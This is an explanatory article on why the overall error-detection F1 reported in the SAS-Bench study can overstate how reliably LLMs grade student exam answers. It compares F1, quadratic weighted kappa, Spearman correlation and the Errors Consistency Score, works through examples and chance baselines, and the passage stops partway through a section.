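# Why overall error-detection scores can overstate how reliably an LLM grades student answers

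## How an LLM's marking is compared with a teacher's

Short-answer scoring means marking exam answers, from a few words to a page of working, against a reference answer. Teachers do this by hand. Researchers now also use large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to mark answers, and check how closely the model's marks match those people gave the same answers. A model used this way is called an LLM grader.

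Most comparisons of an LLM's marking with a teacher's use only the total mark. In *SAS-Bench*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked sixteen models for a total, a mark for each step of the answer, and the causes of error behind the lost marks, chosen from a fixed list with entries such as "Calculation error". An overall detection score, F1, was clearly higher than the Errors Consistency Score, which they designed themselves. From this gap they concluded that a grader can do well at finding the causes of error in an answer and still judge its steps poorly, and that F1 hides this weakness. The gap alone can't support that conclusion, because neither score depends on which step the grader attached a cause to, and even a grader with no skill can get a higher F1 than Errors Consistency Score.

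### One answer, several markings

Suppose a six-mark exam question is to find the perimeter of a rectangle that is 3 cm longer than it is wide and has an area of 40 cm². A student writes three steps.

1. w(w + 3) = 40
2. w² + 3w − 40 = 0, so w = 4
3. Perimeter = 4 + 7 = 11 cm

The first step is right. In the second, the student writes the right equation but solves it incorrectly (w should be 5). In the third, the student adds only two of the rectangle's four sides. The table shows a teacher's marking and three possible markings by an LLM grader.

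| Marker | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 2 | 1, calculation error | 0, incorrect formula | 3 |
| Grader A | 2 | 0, incorrect formula | 1, calculation error | 3 |
| Grader B | 2 | 1, misread question | 0, misread question | 3 |
| Grader C | 2 | 1, calculation error | 0, incorrect formula | 4 |

Grader A gives the right total and names the same two causes as the teacher, but it attaches each cause to the wrong step and gives both steps the wrong mark. A student who trusted this feedback would look for a formula mistake in a line that has none. Grader B gives every mark correctly but for the wrong reasons, and Grader C gets everything right except that it adds up the marks incorrectly.

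The set-up in SAS-Bench makes a grader like Grader C possible. The prompt asks for a total that is the sum of the step marks, but the output format requires the model to write the total before those marks. Lai and colleagues chose this order because models tended to inflate the total when the step marks came first.

The claim about hidden weakness concerns graders like A.

### Scoring the causes of error

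To score the causes, a researcher lays the grader's list for an answer beside the teacher's. A cause on both lists is a hit. One that only the grader names is a false alarm, and one that only the teacher names is a miss. Precision is the share of the grader's causes that are hits; recall is the share of the teacher's causes that the grader found. It is easy to get one of these at the expense of the other, since a grader that names every cause on the menu has perfect recall and dreadful precision. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, an average that stays close to the lower value. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, write it directly in counts:

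F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

Causes that teacher and grader both leave off do not enter the formula.

Results from several answers can be combined in more than one way. Micro-averaging adds up the counts from all the answers, then applies the F1 formula once to the totals. The documentation for scikit-learn, a common software library, defines it the same way on its page *sklearn.metrics.f1 score*.

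| Answer | Teacher's causes | Grader's causes | Hits | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | calculation, formula | calculation, formula | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | calculation | calculation, confused approach | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | formula | calculation | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Pooled | | | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Precision is 3/5, recall is 3/4, and micro-F1 is 6/9, or 0.67. For the same marking, calculating F1 for each answer and averaging the three results gives 0.56, while averaging over the three causes (macro-averaging) gives 0.49. Lipton and colleagues point out that common labels dominate micro-F1, so a grader that identifies "Calculation error" well and rare causes badly can still get a respectable score. Lai and colleagues report micro-F1.

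How much of that 0.67 a grader could get without reading the answers depends on how common the causes are. An appendix to *MoVa* (2025), a study of how well models detect moral values in text, describes a labeller that applies a label at random, as often as the label truly occurs. If the true rate is r, then precision, recall and F1 all equal r, which was 0.19 in that study's data.

A grader with no information about individual answers can do better than that. Lipton and colleagues prove that such a grader maximises expected F1 by applying the label to every answer. Recall is then 1 and precision equals b, the proportion of answers to which the label truly applies, so F1 is 2b/(1 + b). This gives about 0.32 for a label that applies to 19% of answers and 0.67 for one that applies to half. The grader in the table also scored 0.67, after reading the answers.

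Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, calls a measure "chance corrected" if there is a known upper limit on what random guessing can score, whatever the dataset. Micro-averaged measures lack this property. Opitz considers tasks with exactly one label per item, where micro-F1 equals accuracy. Exam answers can have several causes of error, so the two measures can differ, but the arithmetic above shows that the problem with chance remains.

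### Scoring the marks

For total scores the usual measure is quadratic weighted kappa (QWK). Seuti and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *S-GRADES*, a benchmark that brings together 14 datasets of essays and short answers, compute several measures of agreement and error and report QWK as the main one because it is the most widely adopted. Hardy (2026), in *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, pooled 890 QWK results on ten short-answer questions, and complained that nearly every other paper on the same ten questions had either left QWK out or skipped some of the questions. Seuti and Ray Choudhury give the formula:

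QWK = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ), with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / (k − 1)²

Here Oᵢⱼ is the number of answers that got mark i from one marker and mark j from the other, and k is the number of possible marks. Eᵢⱼ is the number of such answers to expect if the two sets of marks were independent. As *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026) explains, E is calculated from how often each marker gives each mark, so a grader gets no credit for just giving a common mark often. The weight w grows with the square of the gap between the two marks, so a two-mark gap counts four times as much as a one-mark gap.

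Suppose a teacher gives four answers 0, 1, 2 and 3. One grader gives them 0, 1, 3 and 3, and a second gives them 0, 3, 2 and 3. Both match the teacher on three of the four answers, but the first is one mark out on the remaining answer and the second is two marks out. The average squared gap from the teacher's marks is 0.25 for the first grader and 1 for the second. If each grader's marks were paired with the teacher's at random, the expected average would be 3 in both cases. QWK is 1 minus the actual average divided by the expected one, so the first grader scores 0.92 and the second 0.67. A grader that gave every answer a 2 would match the teacher once and have a QWK of 0.

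On the quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) scale, 0 is chance-level agreement, 1 is perfect agreement, and negative values are worse than chance. *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026) gives the customary thresholds, under which a QWK above 0.70 is generally acceptable for scoring in live use and one above 0.80 is strong. AlGhamdi (2026), in *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, cites a review of 49 studies in which LLM graders' QWK ranged from 0.45 to 0.99.

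Grader A's marking of the rectangle question still counts as perfect agreement when only totals are compared. Hardy relies on QWK throughout but concedes that it "compresses rich error structure into a single coefficient". Hardy is referring to patterns of disagreement among whole scores, but QWK on totals also contains no information about the steps within an answer.

Sometimes only the order matters. Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, replaces each value with its rank and then correlates the two sets of ranks. With no ties, and with d standing for the difference between an item's two ranks among n items, the formula is:

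ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

For example, a teacher might give five students totals of 9, 7, 6, 4 and 2, while the grader gives them 6, 5, 3, 4 and 1. The grader has swapped the third and fourth students and kept the others in order, so the squared rank differences sum to 2 and the Spearman correlation (ρ) is 0.9. The QWK is only 0.62, because the grader marked four of the five students too harshly, by up to three marks. Spearman correlation doesn't measure that harshness because it depends only on rank order. The Errors Consistency Score applies it to how often each cause of error occurs, where the order of the causes is what matters.

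Spearman correlation (ρ) runs from −1, for a fully reversed order, to 1, for an identical order. Random orderings average 0, but individual values vary widely when the list is short. Five items have 120 possible orders, and five of those give a ρ of 0.9 or more, so a random ordering reaches that level about once in 24 tries.

F1 and Spearman correlation therefore do not share a scale. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and has no fixed chance level. Blind labelling scored 0.19, 0.32 and 0.67 in the examples above, depending on the label's frequency and the guessing strategy. Spearman correlation can be negative, and its chance level is 0. A grader that assigned labels at random, knowing nothing about the answers or about which causes are common, would have an F1 somewhere above zero and a Spearman correlation around zero. That gap would not mean that the grader finds errors well and merely misplaces them,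 so a higher F1 needs some further argument before it can support a conclusion about steps.

### What "consistency" refers to

The word "consistency" is ambiguous in work on automatic grading. It can mean agreement with human markers, agreement between a model's own outputs (such as its total and its step marks), or stability, where the model gives the same marks when it grades the same answers again.

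AlGhamdi tested an LLM's consistency and its agreement with a human grader separately, using handwritten papers from a university course in computer graphics. The grader was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.6. On 20 papers, its totals correlated at 0.97 with AlGhamdi's. It graded 15 other papers twice, a week apart, and the two sets of totals had an intraclass correlation (a standard index of repeatability) of 0.96. Both results are good, but neither guarantees the other. In AlGhamdi's words, "Consistency without agreement means the AI reproduces its own mistakes perfectly". AlGhamdi also cites a 2026 comparison by Xue and colleagues, in which a model's agreement with itself did not correlate with its accuracy against human graders.

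*Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports a larger repeat test, with four separate runs of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash over the same 435 geometry papers. The pass-or-fail verdict was the same in all four runs for 94.7% of candidates, and the correlation with human graders stayed between 0.962 and 0.966. The agreement between runs is reassuring because of the correlation with human graders, since a grader that failed everybody would also give the same verdicts in every run. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports the two measurements separately for this reason, in a study where two small models scored each text three times.

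An LLM's agreement with human markers is also harder to interpret when its marks change from run to run. *Rating Roulette* (2025), a study of LLMs as judges of machine-written text, asks what an agreement of 0.8 with people can mean when the model has low agreement with itself. The 0.8 probably depends partly on which run was used.

Agreement among a model's own outputs is the easiest of the three to check because it doesn't require a teacher. For marks, we can add up the step marks and compare the sum with the total. Grader C fails this check. Grader A passes because its step marks of 2, 0 and 1 add up to 3, but those step marks are still wrong. For explanations, *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) uses an auditing prompt to check whether a judge's stated reasons support the score it gave.

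The claim in SAS-Bench is about agreement with human markers, though the paper's wording does not always make this clear. Lai and colleagues describe one measure as testing "the consistency between overall and step-wise scores", which sounds like a check of the model against itself, and write that another, the Errors Consistency Score, captures "the consistency of reasoning across steps". However, the formulas for both measures compare the model's output with human experts' annotations. Neither formula compares a model's total with its own step marks, or one run with another.

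## The SAS-Bench exam answers and their step labels

SAS-Bench has human annotations for 4,109 answers to 1,030 exam questions. The questions come from the gaokao, China's national college entrance exam, but LLMs wrote all the answers. Lai and colleagues took the questions from GAOKAO-Bench, a public collection of national papers from 2010 to 2022. *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models on GAOKAO Benchmark* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes that collection, which was built to test how well LLMs do on the exam. Zhang and colleagues also had OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo mark the LLMs' answers, and its marks had a Spearman correlation of 0.825 to 0.864 with teachers' marks. That comparison used one mark per question, whereas SAS-Bench also includes marks for the steps and causes for the lost marks.

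| Subject | Question types | Questions | Answers | Error causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | short answer, multiple choice | 47 | 230 | 10 |
| History | short answer | 128 | 640 | 5 |
| Geography | short answer | 28 | 140 | 5 |
| Biology | gap filling | 116 | 576 | 7 |
| Chinese | short answer, gap filling | 181 | 757 | 9 |
| Mathematics | short answer, gap filling | 412 | 1,231 | 9 |
| Politics | short answer | 60 | 240 | 4 |
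| English | gap filling | 49 | 245 | 9 |
| Chemistry | gap filling | 9 | 50 | 7 |

The answers are divided into twelve tasks, each pairing a subject with a question type. The tasks vary widely in size, from 801 answers in mathematics short answer to 50 in chemistry, which cover just nine questions. Lai and colleagues average a model's scores over the twelve tasks, giving each task equal weight, so one chemistry answer affects the average about as much as sixteen mathematics short answers.

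The results for the sixteen models come from a preprint of May 2025. A journal version followed in *Neural Networks* in 2026, and the data seem to have changed little. In *TeachGrade*, Yan, Shen and colleagues (2026), including Lai, cite the journal version and test a new grading method on the same twelve tasks. They still treat the Collaborative Consistency Score, which combines agreement on totals with agreement on step marks, as the benchmark's official measure. They held back 20 answers from each task and tested on 3,829 others, for a total of 4,069 of the original 4,109. Chinese and politics are each 20 answers short. Each gap is the size of one held-back set, so the team may have put those answers aside for some other purpose.

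### How LLMs wrote the answers

For each question, Lai and colleagues generated eight "positive" answers and eight "negative" ones. An LLM produced each positive answer by either rewriting the reference answer in a different style or writing its own. For negative answers to multiple-choice questions, a simple algorithm picked wrong options and an LLM put the choice into words. For negative answers to gap-filling and short-answer questions, the researchers selected fragments of the reference answer, based on the spread of marks they wanted, and told an LLM to introduce errors there.

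Lai and colleagues also used a second method to generate short answers. They split the reference answer into logical steps, deleted some at random and had a smaller model fill in the missing steps. The smaller model made its own mistakes, which they considered more natural than planted errors.

Planted errors can produce answers that no student would write. A correct answer to the rectangle question finds a width of 5 cm and then a perimeter of 26 cm. Suppose an LLM changes the width to 4 cm but leaves the perimeter alone. The perimeter is still right, but it no longer follows from the width. A student who really got 4 cm would more likely go on to 22 cm, and many teachers would give some credit for the method. It is hard to say whether planted errors make grading easier or harder. One mistake in otherwise polished working may stand out, but an answer that contradicts itself is awkward to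 mark. Lai and colleagues list their use of synthetic answers as a key limitation. They defend it by saying that real answers spread evenly over the range of marks in every subject are difficult to collect.

Sixteen answers to each question would make 16,480, so about a quarter remained after filtering. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, gave each answer a provisional mark, and the researchers grouped the answers by mark. Within each group, they removed answers too similar to another one. They measured similarity with BLEU, which counts shared word sequences, and with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of items two texts share by the number found in either.

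The surviving set has more answers with full marks or zero than a real class would produce. Lai and colleagues attribute this mainly to how they selected the data. If an answer's total is zero, every step mark must also be zero, so a grader that recognises a worthless answer can mark every step correctly without judging each one. Much the same is true of perfect answers. Only answers with partial credit test whether a grader can assign marks to the right steps.

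Some tasks barely test whether a grader attaches causes to the right steps. Lai and colleagues describe the mathematics gap-filling questions, which account for 430 answers, as single-step questions that earn either full marks or nothing, so a grader can't attach a cause to the wrong step. But fourteen of the sixteen models had a higher F1 than Errors Consistency Score on this task too, so something other than misplaced causes must be able to produce the gap.

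### Drafting the lists of causes

Teachers explain lost marks in their own words, which makes their explanations hard to compare with a model's. Lai and colleagues therefore restricted both to a fixed list of error descriptions. For each subject and question type, they showed GPT-4o representative questions with reference answers and synthetic responses, and had it generate 50 sets of descriptions of possible errors. Human annotators then merged overlapping descriptions and simplified the wording. The mathematics list includes "Calculation error", "Confused problem-solving approach" and "Incorrect or missing formula usage".

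The finished lists of error causes have between 4 and 10 entries per subject. Lai and colleagues drew up the lists by task but published the counts by subject, so in physics, Chinese and mathematics, which have two tasks each, the list for a single task may be shorter than the count in the table. The categories in such short lists are broad, and a student who reads "Confused problem-solving approach" next to a line of working learns only roughly what went wrong. Short lists also make it easier to name a correct cause by luck, especially in politics, which has four.

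### Dividing, marking and labelling

Eighteen subject experts annotated the answers in two groups of nine. The first group divided each answer into steps, gave every step a mark and a cause of error, and gave the whole answer a total mark. The second group reviewed this work. Where the two groups differed significantly, they discussed the answer until they agreed, and re-annotated it if necessary.

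Lai and colleagues don't report how often the groups agreed. That figure would have been hard to interpret anyway, because the second group was checking existing marks, and people tend to accept a mark more often than they would have given it themselves. Without a comparison between two experts who marked the same answers independently, there is no human ceiling for any of the scores. A model with a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.75 is nearly as good as a second expert if two independent experts would reach 0.80 with each other, but far behind if they would reach 0.98. Experts probably agree less about the causes of errors than about marks, since two competent teachers can agree that a step deserves no marks and still disagree about whether the student's approach was confused or the formula was wrong.

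One published example shows how debatable a step label can be. The annotators divided a student's answer to a ten-mark question about an ellipse into seven steps. The answer earned one mark, for an equation in the third step. The fourth step is just the word "Expanding:", and the annotators gave it 0 and the label "Calculation error". The seventh step, which states the final answers, also got 0 but has no error label. A grader that labelled only the faulty algebra after "Expanding:" would arguably give better feedback, but it would disagree with the annotators on the fourth step.

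The third step also has a label, "Correct step", in the field for causes of error. Correct steps are common, so a detection score that counted this label as a cause would give a grader credit for recognizing steps without errors. Lai and colleagues do not say whether their scores exclude it.

The marks look more consistent than the labels. *Alice* (2026), a German benchmark for scoring short answers, describes the SAS-Bench rubrics as additive, meaning that an answer's total is the sum of the points it earns for separate parts. Rubrics in some other benchmarks instead describe overall levels of performance, and each answer is assigned to exactly one level. Yan and colleagues compared the experts' totals with the sums of their step marks and found a mismatch in only 15 of 3,829 answers. This rules out careless addition, but it can't show whether a second expert would have divided the marks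 in the same way.

The annotations also lack the maximum mark for each step. In one politics answer that Yan and colleagues discuss, a step earned 2 marks for a valid principle that the student had not applied fully. The data don't show whether the step was worth 3 marks or 4. Yan and colleagues estimated a maximum of 3, because that was the most any comparable answer in their sample had earned for the same point. This estimate is too low if nobody in the sample got full credit, so it is hard to tell how serious a one-mark disagreement on a step is.

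### What the models had to produce

Lai and colleagues gave the models the same prompt template, written in Chinese. The template casts the model as a subject expert and includes the question, the full mark, the reference answer with an explanation, the list of causes and the student's answer. It also includes a scoring guideline, which the annotators wrote after finishing each task. The guideline gives the model some of the conventions behind the marks it has to match. When Lai and colleagues removed it for a selection of weaker models, most scores fell.

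The model has to mark each step of the answer independently and choose one or more causes wherever it finds an error. It then returns a machine-readable JSON record with the full mark, the total awarded, and a mark and a set of causes for each step. The template has one slot for the student's answer and an instruction to break the solution into steps. The model's step marks can be compared with the experts' only if both use the same steps, so the answer was presumably already divided when the model received it, but Lai and colleagues do not describe how they ensured that the steps matched.

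The record puts the total before the step marks. With the reverse order, Lai and colleagues saw inflated totals, which they attribute to the models' weak numerical reasoning, but they give no figures for the size of the effect. An LLM writes each number based on the text before it, so the total influences the step marks that follow. Lai and colleagues wanted this influence, but it also means that a wrong total can distort the step marks. A model that reasons at length before answering can avoid this by marking the steps in its reasoning before it fills in the record.

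The rules for the record are also looser than the instruction to add up the step marks. They require only that the sum not exceed the total, so Grader C's record would have been valid even though the step marks added up to 3 and the total was 4.

### The models and their age

Lai and colleagues divide the sixteen models into two groups of eight. The first contains reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The second, which they call "RLHF-based", contains models tuned on human feedback that mostly answer straight away. It includes DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and several smaller models from the Qwen, Llama and GLM families. Some of the models are odd choices for a grading test. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, for example, specializes in formal mathematical proofs, so there is little reason to expect it to mark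 history answers well.

The newest of these models, including the two Qwen3 models, date from April 2025. The only OpenAI model is GPT-4o mini, from July 2024, and there are none from Anthropic or Google. The results therefore come mostly from open models released in early 2025 or before, many of them small. By October 2026, Yan and colleagues were running DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B on the same tasks.

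Five of the sixteen graders had also helped to write the answers, so each may have marked some of its own work. GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3 generated synthetic answers, and GLM4-9B, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama3-8B filled in deleted steps. A model that made a mistake when filling in a step could easily fail to recognise the same mistake when marking it, while a model told to plant an error might find that error easier to spot. Lai and colleagues do not break the results down by which model wrote the answer, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

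The SAS-Bench paper also reports no error bars, on the grounds that repeated runs would have cost too much. The reasoning models ran at a temperature of 0.6, which adds randomness to the output, so a second run would have given somewhat different marks. With only 50 chemistry answers, a few changed marks could noticeably shift a model's score.

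## What the overall F1 score counts and what it discards

Lai and colleagues describe their overall detection score in an appendix. For each answer, they merge the causes of error from all the steps into one list and remove duplicates, once for the annotators' labels and once for the model's. They then compare the two lists for each answer and calculate micro-F1 for the whole task. (They write that they merge causes "for each question", but each record in the data holds one answer, so this presumably means one list per answer.)

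The annotators attached nine error labels to the seven steps of the ellipse answer: "Calculation error" to five steps, "Confused problem-solving approach" to three and "Incorrect or missing formula usage" to one. Merging reduces these to three labels, one for each cause. A grader that gave eight of the nine labels to the right steps and missed only the formula error would have two of the three causes in its merged list, so its F1 on this answer would be 0.8. A grader that found nothing wrong until the last step and put all three causes there would get an F1 of 1, even though the annotators recorded no cause of error at that step.

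Merging the causes from different steps discards which step each cause came from and how many steps share it. F1 is also calculated without marks, so a grader that names a calculation error but deducts no marks gets the same F1 as one that names the same error and gives the step zero.

Merging tends to lose more information when answers have more steps. In the part of the data that Yan and colleagues tested, English gap-filling answers have 9.6 steps on average (2,158 steps in 225 answers) and mathematics short answers have 5.4. A student who makes one kind of mistake in eight steps of an English answer gets the same merged list as a student who makes it once. Merging loses nothing in mathematics gap filling, because every answer is a single step.

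Pooling the counts over a task also lets bad answers dominate the score, because an answer with five causes affects it about as much as five answers with one cause each. The location of a mistake probably matters least in these answers, because they have few marks to assign to the right steps. If the grader agrees that an answer is fully correct, both lists are empty and the answer adds nothing to the counts. A correct answer can therefore only lower the score, through false alarms.

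### Two causes swapped

In a four-step answer, a teacher finds a calculation error in step 2 and a formula error in step 4. The model reports a formula error in step 2 and a calculation error in step 4.

| | Teacher | Model | Hits | False alarms | Misses | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged causes | calculation, formula | calculation, formula | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Faulty steps | 2, 4 | 2, 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
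| Step-and-cause pairs | 2 calculation, 4 formula | 2 formula, 4 calculation | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The score has to count pairs of steps and causes to catch the swap. The middle row covers a natural first fix, which is to check which steps the model flagged as well as which causes it named. That check would miss the swap because the model has the right steps and the right causes, and only the pairing is wrong.

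A score of 1 is clearly too high for Grader A, because its feedback would mislead a student about both faulty steps, though 0 seems harsh given that it found them.

So merged F1 can hide the kind of failure that worries Lai and colleagues, but it can't show whether the sixteen models often fail this way. The models returned causes for each step, so Lai and colleagues could have calculated F1 over step-and-cause pairs, but they do not report it.

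### What a grader can score without reading

A grader can also raise its merged F1 by knowing which mistakes are common. Suppose one cause occurs in 60% of answers, answers have 1.5 causes on average, and a grader names the common cause every time without reading anything. Over 100 answers, it gets 60 hits and 40 false alarms. The annotators listed 150 causes, so it misses 90. Its F1 is 120/(120 + 40 + 90), or 0.48.

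This grader can improve its score by naming more causes. If a task has five causes, which occur in 60%, 40%, 30%, 15% and 5% of answers, the average is still 1.5 causes per answer. The table gives the results for 100 answers.

| Named on every answer | Hits | False alarms | Misses | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common cause | 60 | 40 | 90 | 0.48 |
| Two most common | 100 | 100 | 50 | 0.57 |
| Three most common | 130 | 170 | 20 | 0.58 |
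| All five | 150 | 350 | 0 | 0.46 |

Adding a cause to the fixed list raises F1 when the share of answers with that cause is more than half the current F1. The third cause narrowly meets this condition, with a share of 0.30 against a threshold of 0.29, and the fourth does not. Assigning causes at random, each at its true rate, as in *MoVa*, would score about 0.42, which is lower than any of these fixed lists.

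These numbers are illustrative. The SAS-Bench paper gives no baseline of this kind, and the real frequencies of the causes could make the figure higher or lower. Choosing a fixed list also requires some idea of which causes are common, although "Calculation error" is an easy guess for mathematics.

*Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026) reports a similar problem in a real classifier, which assigned topics to Reuters news stories. One version always predicted "earn", a very common topic. Its micro-F1 was 41.6 out of 100, but its macro-F1, which gives rare topics equal weight, was only 10.9. A second version no longer overused "earn", and its macro-F1 rose to 38.2 with almost no change in micro-F1. Readers who saw only micro-F1, as readers of the SAS-Bench paper do, would have thought the two versions about equally good.

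*Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025), a study of models that label distorted patterns of thinking in text, does report a baseline. It calculates the weighted F1 that random labels would score on each dataset if they followed the true class frequencies. For three classes with shares a, b and c of the data, that score is a² + b² + c². Simulated random labelling closely matched the formula. The study then reports a kappa score, which measures how far a model improves on the baseline.

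A kappa score is usually the improvement over chance divided by the largest possible improvement. With the invented frequencies above, an F1 of 0.58 would give a kappa of 0.27 if the baseline is random labelling, and zero if the baseline is the best fixed list.

### The scores of the sixteen models

Lai and colleagues report F1 out of 100. DeepSeek-R1 has the highest average over the twelve tasks, at 57.94, and DeepSeek-V3 is close behind at 57.79. Each beats the other on six tasks, so the ranking between them means little. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, the model built for formal proofs, is last with 32.81. Half of the models average above 50.

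The last column of the table below shows what a grader would score by naming every listed cause for every answer, assuming an average of 1.5 causes per answer. The list lengths are the published ones for whole subjects, so the last column may be too low for physics, Chinese and mathematics.

| Task | Causes on list | Lowest F1 | Highest F1 | Best model | Naming every cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
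| Physics, short answer | 10 | 33.67 | 51.82 | DeepSeek-R1 | 26 |
| Physics, multiple choice | 10 | 35.11 | 67.84 | Qwen3-8B | 26 |
| History, short answer | 5 | 27.44 | 45.76 | GPT-4o mini | 46 |
| Geography, short answer | 5 | 27.57 | 45.54 | Llama 3.3 70B | 46 |
| Biology, gap filling | 7 | 47.36 | 67.79 | DeepSeek-V3 | 35 |
| Chinese, gap filling | 9 | 23.62 | 92.24 | DeepSeek-V3 | 29 |
| Chinese, short answer | 9 | 29.55 | 65.34 | Qwen2.5-14B | 29 |
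| Mathematics, short answer | 9 | 26.98 | 65.19 | DeepSeek-R1 | 29 |
| Mathematics, gap filling | 9 | 23.79 | 68.76 | Llama3-8B | 29 |
| Politics, short answer | 4 | 20.51 | 60.47 | DeepSeek-R1 | 55 |
| English, gap filling | 9 | 30.59 | 69.64 | Llama 3.3 70B | 29 |
| Chemistry, gap filling | 7 | 19.65 | 56.77 | Qwen2.5-32B | 35 |

Lai and colleagues take the F1 results to mean that current models are "generally capable of identifying the overall set of error causes" in an answer. That is a generous reading, since the best average F1 was 58 out of 100. If a grader names as many causes as the annotators did, its precision and recall both equal its F1. With an F1 of 58, 42% of the causes such a grader names are not on the annotators' lists, and it misses 42% of the causes that are, so a teacher would have to check every answer it graded.

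Chinese gap filling is the only task on which any model scored above 70. DeepSeek-V3 reached 92.24, and three other models passed 85. Without this task, DeepSeek-V3's average falls from 57.79 to 54.65.

The results look worst in history and geography. If answers in those subjects have about 1.5 causes on average, a grader that ticked all five causes every time would have beaten all sixteen models on both tasks. This depends heavily on the assumed average, because at one cause per answer that grader would score only 33, and fourteen models would beat it in history. Still, the best history score, GPT-4o mini's 45.76, is weak evidence that a model can tell what is wrong with a history answer.

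On physics multiple-choice questions, thirteen of the sixteen models had F1 scores between 43 and 49, even though some marked far more accurately than others. DeepSeek-R1's marks were close to perfect, with a Collaborative Consistency Score of 95.01 out of 100, while the much smaller DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B scored 29.24. Yet the smaller model had the higher F1, 47.95 against 45.71. The F1 scores may be so close because most of the models named the same one or two common causes on nearly every wrong answer, but the published scores aren't enough to confirm this.

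F1 seems to measure real skill on some tasks. In mathematics short answer, the four models that score above 60 all have at least 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, a rough measure of its size), and the 7-billion-parameter models score lowest. DeepSeek-R1 scores 65.19 on this task, well above the 29 for naming everything and also above the best fixed list in the invented example. The averages are also in a plausible order, with the strongest general models at the top.

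Without human performance for comparison, it is hard to say what counts as a strong score. Yan and colleagues report agreement only on marks, so their results don't show whether newer models are better at naming causes.

### Does "Correct step" count as a cause?

The annotators' "Correct step" label could change all of these scores, and there are three ways the calculation could have treated it.

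If Lai and colleagues removed the "Correct step" label before comparing the lists, the scores measure what they appear to measure. If they left it in and the models could use it too, F1 is too high. If they left it in the annotators' lists but didn't offer it to the models, F1 is too low, because a model that followed the prompt would leave the field empty for a correct step, and each "Correct step" label would count as a miss.

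The difference could be large. Suppose the annotators and a grader each list 150 real causes across 100 answers and share 75 of them, which gives an F1 of 0.50. Now suppose the annotators use "Correct step" in 80 of the answers.

| Treatment of "Correct step" | Hits | False alarms | Misses | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 75 | 75 | 75 | 0.50 |
| Used by both, in 80 answers each, 75 of them shared | 150 | 80 | 80 | 0.65 |
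| Used only by the annotators | 75 | 75 | 155 | 0.39 |

In this made-up case, changing how one label is treated moves F1 by about 26 points, roughly the gap between the best and worst of the sixteen averages. The paper's description of the calculation fits all three treatments, so readers can't tell which one it used. The choice matters most for answers that are largely right, where "Correct step" may be one of only two labels on the merged list.

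## What the Errors Consistency Score measures

The Errors Consistency Score (ECS) is calculated from the same labels as F1, the causes of error assigned to each step. Merged F1 records only whether a cause occurs in an answer, while ECS also counts how many steps it occurs in and compares how the model and the human experts rank the causes by frequency.

Lai and colleagues calculate it in five stages:

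1. For each answer, count the steps that carry each cause. In the ellipse answer, for example, the experts' count for "Calculation error" is 5.
2. Divide the answer's total by the full mark, and use the result to place the answer in a low, medium or high score band.
3. Within each band, add up the counts for each cause.
4. Within each band, calculate the Spearman correlation between the model's counts and the experts' counts.
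5. Average the three correlations.

In symbols, Eᵢⱼ is the number of steps in answer i that carry cause j, and Mₖ[j] is the count for cause j in band k:

Mₖ[j] = Σ Eᵢⱼ, over all answers i in band k

ECS = (ρ_low + ρ_medium + ρ_high) / 3

The cut-offs between the bands are quantiles, which normally put about a third of the answers in each band. Lai and colleagues don't say whether the quantiles come from the experts' totals or the model's.

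Here is an invented example for one band and a list of four causes.

| Cause | Experts' count | Model's count | Experts' rank | Model's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation error | 40 | 55 | 1 | 1 |
| Confused approach | 25 | 18 | 2 | 3 |
| Incorrect formula | 22 | 30 | 3 | 2 |
| Misread question | 9 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The model ranks two neighbouring causes in the wrong order, so ρ is 0.8. If ρ were 1 and 0.4 in the other two bands, ECS would be 0.73, or 73 on the paper's scale of −100 to 100.

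The score depends only on ranks, so a model that reported three times as many errors of every kind as the experts would still get 1. Reversing two causes with counts of 25 and 22 lowers the score as much as reversing two with counts of 39 and 10, although the first mistake is trivial.

### What pooling removes

Lai and colleagues pool the labels because answers have few steps and few types of error, which would make a comparison at the level of single steps unstable. For example, if the list has five causes and an answer contains one error, the correlation for that answer is 1 when the model names the right cause and −0.25 when it names any other single cause. An average of such correlations would vary a lot, and the correlation is undefined for an answer with no errors.

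Pooling fixes this by adding up the labels over the steps of each answer and then over all the answers in the band. The first sum discards which step an error was in, and the second discards which student made it. Shuffling the model's labels among all the steps of all the answers in a band would therefore give exactly the same ECS.

So ECS can't detect the swap that Grader A made on the rectangle question, because Grader A's count for each cause is 1, the same as the teacher's.

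Because ECS pools answers, a model's wrong ranking on one question can be offset by the opposite mistake on another. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) avoids this by calculating the same correlation separately for each multiple-choice question. It ranks the question's options by how often students choose them and by the probability a model assigns them, then correlates the two rankings.

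Take six answers in the same band, each with one error.

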